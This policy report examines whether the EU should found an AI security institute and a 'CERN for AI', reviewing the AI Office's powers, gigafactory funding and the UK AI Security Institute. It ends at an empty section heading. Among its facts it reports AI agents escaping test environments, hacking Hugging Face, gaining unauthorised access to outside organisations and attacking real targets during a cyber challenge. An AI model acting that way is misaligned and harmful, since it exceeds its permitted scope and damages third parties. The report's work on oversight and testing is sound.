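# Whether the EU should create dedicated institutions for AI security and AI research

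## The two proposed bodies and the EU institutions that already exist

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, a law in force since 2024 that sets safety duties for companies offering AI in its market. Most of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available or under development, are American or Chinese. In response, European officials, researchers and think tanks have proposed two new public institutions. One is a security body that would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and warn governments about the results. The other is a central research laboratory that would employ scientists and give them enough computing power to build advanced models themselves. Its supporters usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics organisation near Geneva.

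Neither body exists at EU level in the form its advocates want. The European Commission, the EU's executive, plans to have a model-testing capacity working in 2027, and in December 2026 it announced a public-private laboratory with seven countries.

### What each body would do

A security body tests models that others have built. Its staff get access to a model, ideally before the developer releases it, and try to make it do harmful things, such as breaking into a computer network or giving practical help with a biological weapon. They measure how far the model gets and how well the developer's safeguards hold, and report to the developer and the government. The UK AI Security Institute is the usual template. Germany has decided to set up its own institute, and The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI safety institute* lists its tasks as analysing the capabilities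 and risks of models, cooperating with similar bodies abroad and developing shared standards. Institutes of this type usually have no regulatory powers, so they can tell a minister that a model is dangerous but cannot take it off the market.

A research centre would build AI systems rather than check them. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes giving leading researchers first-rate resources and the freedom to develop AI that people can trust. Supporters disagree about how literally to take the comparison with CERN. Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* favours a public-private institute. By contrast, Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists purely public funding among CERN's defining features, along with independence from industry and a single physical site. The AI professor Holger Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens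 also want one pan-European centre on the real CERN model, and CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports their condition that nobody dilute or repackage the idea. The label "CERN for AI" therefore covers at least two different institutions: a developer that competes in the market and a scientific organisation that keeps its distance from it.

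The two proposals are often made together because both respond to concern about depending on foreign companies for a technology that matters to security. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, argues for a laboratory on grounds of security and sovereignty as well as prosperity. The Centre has also argued that concentrating research in dedicated facilities makes it easier to impose strict security and limit access to sensitive work. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, likewise treats economic strength and protection from AI-enabled shocks as parts of one problem. Both bodies would also need powerful computers and would recruit from the small pool of people with inside knowledge of frontier models.

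Whether to create each body is still a separate decision. A European laboratory would not give European testers access to an American company's unreleased model, and even a good testing institute would leave Europe buying its models abroad. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that a world-class AI developer would need €30–35 billion over three years. A testing institute needs a small fraction of that. Putting both jobs in one organisation would also create a conflict of interest, because the testers would be judging their own employer's models and those of its competitors.

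### The institutions the EU already has

**The AI Office** is a regulator within the Commission, the EU's political executive. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act and has legal powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. Its job of checking compliance with this one law is narrower than advising 27 governments on threats.

**ENISA**, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, helps member states and EU institutions prepare for and respond to cyberattacks. Under the European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, presented in July 2026, ENISA will help write a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI systems for cybersecurity purposes. It does not supervise AI developers, and its remit does not cover dangers outside cybersecurity, such as biological weapons.

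**The Joint Research Centre** is the Commission's in-house science service, with laboratories in several member states. Its researchers provide evidence and technical advice on AI and many other subjects to the departments that write and enforce EU policy. It does not train frontier models.

**The EuroHPC joint undertaking**, a partnership of the EU, participating countries and private members, buys and runs supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), it has deployed 12 of them and oversees 19 "AI factories", which offer computing time and support to researchers and smaller companies. It does not run its own model-building laboratory. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) describes even the most advanced AI factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models.

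**Horizon Europe** is the EU's research fund for 2021 to 2027. The Centre for Future Generations says its €30–35 billion estimate equals a third of the fund. Horizon Europe pays for projects and partnerships, including up to €1.66 billion for EuroHPC. According to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*, it also provides €107 million for RAISE, a distributed network for AI in science. But Horizon Europe employs no scientists, and its grants are temporary.

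### The gigafactory programme

The EU's largest commitment in this area is to computers. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC opened a call for tenders to choose the consortia that will build and run up to seven AI gigafactories, which the Council defines as facilities big enough to handle very large AI models from development to mass use. The sites come in two sizes. The figures below for EU money and relative capacity come from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), and the chip counts come from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

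| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Advanced AI chips per site | at least 75,000 | at least 100,000 |
| Final capacity, compared with Europe's strongest AI factory | at least 3 times | at least 4 times |
| EU money per site, phase one | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | up to €400 million more | up to €800 million more |
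| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The minimum of 100,000 chips applies only to the three large gigafactory sites. Some press coverage, including *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), gave it as the minimum for every site.

The headline total of €30 billion combines €10 billion of public money with €20 billion of private money that the Commission hopes to attract. If all seven sites go ahead, the EU would contribute €1 billion in phase one and €4 billion in phase two, and member states would have to match it. Open Future points out that only the first billion is a firm EU commitment. The rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have yet to agree. National funding is also slow. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium sites to February so that member states could finish their budget procedures,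 according to a notice of 5 November in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

The rules also tie public money to private spending, so the EU's permitted contribution shrinks if private investors put in less. Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, the EU may cover at most 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure. The participating states must at least match that, and the consortium pays the remaining investment and all the running costs. A large site would therefore need about €5.9 billion of computing infrastructure to draw the full €1 billion. Applied to all seven sites, the cap implies roughly €29 billion of investment, close to the headline figure.

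In return, the public side gets computing time in proportion to what it paid, so at the 17% ceiling with equal matching it would control about a third of each site's capacity. The consortium manages the facility, but a public board must approve any change of ownership or strategic purpose and any sensitive access deals with non-EU organisations.

One consortium that plans to bid, made up of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton, wants to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden into a single gigafactory (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). EuroHPC intends to select the winners in early 2027 and expects operations to begin within 18 months. The chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*), so "sovereign" computing refers to where the machines are and who controls them, not who makes them.

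EuroHPC may give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models, and its governing board may write special access rules for security-related work. A research centre or a testing body could therefore use a gigafactory instead of building its own. If the sites open on time, the lack of a large enough computer will no longer be an argument for a research centre, though its advocates can still say that no European team exists to use a third of a gigafactory for a single purpose.

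### Which powers belong to the EU and which to its members

The EU can act only where its treaties give it the power to do so, and all other powers stay with the member states. The important provision for a security body is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

The EU can test AI models under the AI Act, which rests on its power to regulate the internal market. The Commission can therefore examine a model much as it would any other product with safety rules. But an EU body could not direct national intelligence services, and the EU treaties let a government withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The boundary between product safety and national security is awkward in practice, because the AI Office and an intelligence service could both need to know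 whether a model can break into a power grid's control system. The AI Office would treat this as a question of product safety, although the intelligence service, which would treat it as one of national security, probably knows more about who would attempt such an attack.

Under Article 4(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016), the EU may run research programmes, but doing so must not prevent member states from running their own. In most other fields that the EU shares with its members, such as the internal market, states can no longer legislate on a point once the EU has done so. The research rule makes a European laboratory easy to justify legally, but it also means that the EU cannot close or merge national laboratories to fund and staff the new one. National governments would have to choose to concentrate money and people there.

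### The legal forms open to a new body

| Form | Who controls it | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission department | The Commission | EU budget | AI Office, Joint Research Centre |
| EU agency | A board of member states and the Commission, within a mandate set by EU law | Mainly the EU budget | ENISA |
| Joint undertaking | A governing board of the EU and its partners | The EU, participating states and sometimes companies | EuroHPC |
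| Treaty organisation outside the EU | A council of the states that signed | Contributions from those states | CERN |
| Company or foundation owned by states | Its shareholders or founders, under one country's law | The owners, with private investors if they wish | European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility near Hamburg |
| Contract or grant awarded through a call | The winner runs itself; the public funder sets the terms | EU budget, for a fixed period | Horizon Europe projects |

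The forms differ most in how hard they are to start and how easily they end. A new agency needs a law passed by both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. A treaty organisation needs every founding state to ratify its treaty, which can take years, but after that no single government can easily withdraw the organisation's funding. A contract needs no new law, but it expires on a set date, and a contractor cannot normally exercise a regulator's powers.

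Joint undertakings are an intermediate option. Under Articles 187 and 188 of the same treaty (European Union, 2020), the Council can create one on a proposal from the Commission and only has to consult Parliament. EuroHPC shows how fast an existing one can take on new work. The Council gave it the legal basis for gigafactories in January 2026, nine months after the Commission launched its plan to expand AI computing in April 2025. Article 187 is meant for carrying out EU research and development programmes, so it suits a laboratory well, but a security body only as far as its work counts as research.

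Some member states can start a laboratory within the EU framework without waiting for all 27 to join. Article 184 allows supplementary research programmes in which only some states take part and pay, and Article 185 lets the EU join programmes that several states have started themselves.

### Three questions for any new institution

The gap the body would fill needs to be described as a specific missing capacity that someone could build and check, as in "no European authority can test a model before its release". A description like "Europe is behind in AI" is too vague to design anything around.

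An existing body might be able to fill that gap with more money, more staff or a wider mandate. The EuroHPC amendment took about nine months, and it would probably be hard to set up a new body that quickly.

A security body could fail if developers refuse it access or if public salaries are too low to attract people who could work for those same developers. A research centre could lose its purpose if governments insist on spreading it across many sites, or if its funding arrives after the technology it was meant to match has advanced.

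## The AI Office and what it can already test

The AI Office has the legal right to examine frontier models, so it is the obvious existing body to consider before creating a new one. Until 2 August 2026 it could only engage informally with developers, but it can now compel them to cooperate, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. How much it can test in practice also depends on its staff and contractors.

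### From classification to withdrawal

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission sole authority over general-purpose AI models, which the AI Office exercises on its behalf. Supervising a model with systemic risk can involve six steps.

1. Classification (Articles 51 and 52). A model falls into this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative.
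2. Risk assessment and model report (Articles 55 and 56). The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce its large-scale risks. It also has to report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The model report comes from the Code of Practice, the voluntary document for which Article 56 provides. Companies that sign the Code send the Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release.
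3. Information requests (Article 91). The Commission can ask for the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance.
4. Access for evaluation (Article 92). If the documents leave questions open, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider has to open the model to them through a programming interface or other technical means, and that can include the source code.
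5. Required mitigation (Article 93). The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and well-supported concern about it.
6. Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93). The Commission can limit the model's availability in the EU or have the provider take it off the market.

Under the condition in the fifth step, the Commission cannot order mitigation of a systemic risk without an evaluation, so the Office loses one of its main powers if it cannot test well. Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawal, but a company would almost certainly go to court over a ban imposed without a test.

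According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and formal powers are reserved for cases where these are not enough.

The Act limits the Office in two ways. It has no licensing system, so a provider does not need the Office's approval to release a model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), but she cannot make them wait for the Commission's own tests. The Act also excludes military uses, as the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, acknowledged at a hearing covered in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

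### What a fine could cost

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion in the previous financial year could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A 7% rate applies to banned AI practices, such as manipulative systems, but not to model providers' duties, although some coverage gives it as the Office's maximum.

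Losing the EU market could cost more than a fine. If the same developer earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, and all of that depended on one model, withdrawing the model there would cost it about €333 million in turnover a month. The loss would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission did not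 name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them in recent months (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the EU's new rules for AI products, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but can be fined for a false answer. Article 91, which covers models, does not treat simple requests differently, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request. A provider that relied on the title and did not answer would therefore risk a fine.

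The harder cases are two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

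*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So in its most serious cases so far, the Office has publicly reached the third of the six steps. It has not announced a compulsory evaluation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

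The legal dispute is about when the Act starts to apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Lawyers who doubt that it does point out that both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading seems plausible, because the duty to assess risks would mean little if it ignored what a company's own tests had revealed. If the companies win, the Office's compulsory powers will begin only after the period when independent testing is most useful.

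### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It did not change the supervisory powers over models or the fines in Article 101. Its main change for the Office was to give it sole authority over most AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

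The AI Office's powers over these products are in some ways stronger than those over models. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices. They can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to cooperate. The articles on models don't provide for inspections of premises or daily penalties. The Office could therefore search a developer's premises in Dublin to investigate a chatbot, but would have to rely on requests and remote access to investigate the model inside it.

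This also gives the same staff more to do. The AI safety unit works on models, but the Office as a whole now also has to supervise many consumer products.

### The Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the Office and national authorities. The Commission appointed its 60 members to renewable two-year terms in June 2026, and they chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several people who run or work for organisations that test frontier models.

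The panel's one formal power is to send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do this if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk at EU level, and the Office can respond with an evaluation under Article 92. It can also alert the Office to a model that belongs in the systemic-risk category but is not yet there. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI systems.

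The panel's members give the Office expertise it would struggle to hire. However, most of them have academic jobs and the panel has no laboratory, so it can tell the Office what to test and how to interpret the results but cannot do the testing itself.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice shifts part of the testing to developers and the evaluators they engage. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to test their models internally and to have qualified, independent external evaluators test them too. Under Measure 7.4, they must send the Office any available reports from those evaluators along with the model report.

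A provider can skip external testing in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The second is when the provider searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If there are too few qualified evaluators, a provider can therefore release a model without an outside test and still comply with the Code.

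The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most leading organisations that evaluate AI models before release are based outside the EU. The Commission plans to propose criteria for who qualifies as an evaluator and to support the new EU evaluation capacity as a European option.

External reports still have limited independence, because the developer chooses the evaluator, decides how much access to give and usually sets the timetable. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Signing the Code also does not create a legal presumption that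 the company complies.

### The tests the Office buys

The Office has already hired outside groups to build tests for its own use. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender called "Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety", with a total value of €9.08 million and six lots:

| Lot | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks |
| 2 | Cyber offence |
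| 3 | Loss of control |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as harm from the way institutions use AI |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents |

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation based in California, leads the consortium for the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors add work on threat modelling, CBRN weapons and test engineering. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a three-year project. The consortium will hold workshops with the Office to determine how someone might use a model in a CBRN attack and what level of capability should cause alarm. It will then turn existing tests into a standard procedure, try to defeat the safeguards of frontier models, and brief the Commission as new models appear.

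This gives the Office access to people who already know how to test for biological weapons risk, without having to recruit them. But the sums are small. Split evenly over six lots and three years, €9.08 million is about €500,000 per lot per year, and six organisations share the money in the CBRN lot. That could pay for a good set of tests and periodic assessments, but not for a large permanent team that can examine every major release within days.

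The field is also small enough for roles to overlap. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the Scientific Panel, which advises the Office on evaluating models. It helps that the Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, but a larger pool of evaluators would make such overlaps easier to avoid.

### Staff, budget and pay

The Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in June 2026 in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The total matches the 140 the Commission planned when it set out the Office's structure in May 2024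 (Eunews, 2024).

Virkkunen's reply did not include a budget. The Office is part of a Commission department and, unlike an EU agency, does not publish separate accounts, so the €9.08 million tender is the clearest public figure for the cost of any of its safety work.

In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm calls the Office a cautionary example for governments that want to attract AI experts. He says it has some excellent staff but criticizes its rigid pay scales, its months-long hiring process, and its practice of recruiting in proportion to nationality.

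Good evidence supports the complaint about slow hiring. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Looking Ahead* that by March 2025 the Office had carried out no technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. By then the UK institute had tested 16 models. The Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until enforcement was about to begin and the Office was about two years old (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

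As Grimm describes, EU staff rules set salaries by grade, so a manager cannot simply match an offer from a frontier developer. The Office has still hired some of the people it needs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* lists recruits from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, and reports that two hiring rounds brought in 27 technology specialists. These hires show that the mission can outweigh the salary for some experts, but they reveal little about how many others never applied or how long the recruits will stay.

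EU staff rules call for recruitment from the broadest possible geographical base, but they forbid reserving posts for citizens of a particular country. The requirement that staff normally be EU citizens is a stricter barrier, since it rules out most British and American specialists. The clearest case of selection by nationality is the Scientific Panel, where the Commission allowed at most three members from any one country. All 27 member states have at least one expert on the panel, and seven have exactly three. Because expertise in the field is concentrated in a few places, the cap has probably kept out some strong candidates, although the Commission still appointed 13 people from outside the EU.

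The Commission has not directly answered the criticism of pay. Virkkunen replied by pointing to the safety unit's size and technical background. The 2026 amendment goes a little further. A new paragraph in Article 64 requires that the Office receive adequate resources, and the preamble mentions enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Both passages make this subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, and neither sets a number or changes the pay scales.

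### What the Office can do alone

The Office does not need a new institution to demand documents, compare a developer's claims with outside reports, obtain access to a model or remove it from the market. With more than 40 people in its safety unit, it should also be able to repeat some of a developer's tests and run standard tests itself.

The AI Office has to pay outside contractors for specialist work, above all on CBRN weapons, and for the extra staff needed to test several major models at once. Article 92 allows this, since the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. But the FAR.AI contract runs for three years, so unless another contract follows, the Office would lose that team in early 2029 and keep only the tests and what its own staff had learned from working with the team.

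## The UK AI Security Institute as a model

The UK AI Security Institute has more in-house expertise than the AI Office but none of its legal powers. It employs more than 100 technical staff, and leading developers have let it examine their models before release, though no law requires them to.

### Money, staff and place in government

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed the institute and moved its work closer to policing and national security. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes a new team on criminal misuse of AI and partnerships with the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

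In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute described itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it was part of a ministry, not a separate agency. It reported funding of £66 million (roughly €75 million) per financial year, which is less than the €100 million the EU may put into the first phase of a single medium-sized gigafactory. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power and can draw on over £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

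The institute's senior staff have close ties to the prime minister's office, the intelligence services and the AI industry. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI and used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, who was appointed interim director, had been AI chief at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, whom the government named director in August 2026, is a longstanding government adviser who helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

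The institute can pay more than the British government usually does and can hire foreigners, which Grimm considers two of the main reasons for its success. It still pays less than the private sector.

Some of the institute's teams measure dangerous capabilities, including how far models can help with cyberattacks, carry out AI research by themselves, copy themselves or manipulate people. Others try to defeat developers' safeguards, study whether models behave as intended, and work on ways to control models that do not.

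### How a pre-deployment test works

The institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and the developer can refuse without breaking any law. Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that the company announced in April 2026.

The testers then work with some safety filters disabled and give the model access to the open internet, as the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains, because they want to know what the model could do in the wrong hands. If every filter were on, the score would mostly measure how well the filters work.

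The institute then runs the model through tests that earlier models have also taken. According to *That Mythos moment*, an analysis by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute has used the same cyber tests since 2023 and can therefore compare models directly. It adds harder tests as models improve.

The institute works with the developer to fix any weaknesses it finds, ideally before many people use the model. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described this as the purpose of the work in the government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the developer decides what to change and when to release the model. The institute informs the government and publishes some of its findings on its website.

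### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the institute gave the model. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. At the top two of four difficulty levels, the institute averaged five runs per model and allowed up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

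Such challenges test single skills, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from that failure, because the model got stuck in the IT part of the network before reaching the industrial part.

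Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not how reliably. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model, which solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The first successes on "Cooling Tower" are better evidence of progress than the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones", which could be chance.

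The test's design could understate or overstate the model's abilities. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget might get further. But the simulated networks had no defenders and less protective software than many real ones, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

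Repeating the tests also lets the institute estimate how fast AI capabilities are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A government that had planned its cyber defences around the first estimate would have been far behind within six months.

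Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but less certain practical gains in finding them. The institute's results were useful in this debate because they came from neither Anthropic nor its rivals.

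### The July 2026 incident

Permissive tests can cause harm. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The institute had run one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs the AI agents had gone beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published a report a week later.

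*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

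A European testing body would face the same risk. It would need its own security team and tight control over internet access from the first day, and it would have to settle in advance who is liable if a test damages someone else's systems. The AI Office currently contracts some of this testing to small outside groups, and such an incident could ruin them.

### What admirers credit it with

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with drawing top technical experts into government. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes, including in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free software for building and running tests. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar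 bodies, often with British help.

The spread of Inspect is the easiest of these achievements to verify, since other testers could have chosen a different tool. The number of vulnerabilities, which comes from the parent ministry's annual report, does not indicate how serious they were or whether any developer postponed a release because of them. Grimm adds that the institute did much to publicise Mythos's cybersecurity capabilities. That may be its most important service to other European governments, most of which could not check Anthropic's statements themselves.

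### The loss of access in autumn 2026

In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "continue to work closely" with the institute (ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established*). In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for British testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this had never happened before. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the company gave no reason and did not connect the decision with the July incident.

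A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official who said the policy applied "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations.

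The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, because the institute had already missed its release by 9 September. The reversal allows companies to share their models but does not require it, so the institute still needs the developer's goodwill and, in practice, the US government's consent.

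### The proposed remedies

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants access to AI models to have a basis in law. In November 2026 its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and of any power to stop their deployment. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

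The UK government has taken only a partial step. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and later regulations will set the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

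Yet in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his reason, which was that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it regulated alone. The two positions are compatible if ministers want the power to investigate particular cases but not a duty to test every model.

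Reynolds has a point, because a developer could release a model later in Britain, or not at all, without losing much. But the voluntary system did not protect access either. A statutory duty might have helped in September, when the White House made a request rather than issuing an order, because Anthropic could have answered that British law required it to share the model. A British statute would probably have achieved little against a formal American export ban.

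To make the institute less dependent on early access, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, and that it invest in research on verifying claims about AI systems and tracing what AI agents do. This would keep it useful during another interruption, but the institute still could not tell ministers what an unreleased model can do.

### What the EU could copy

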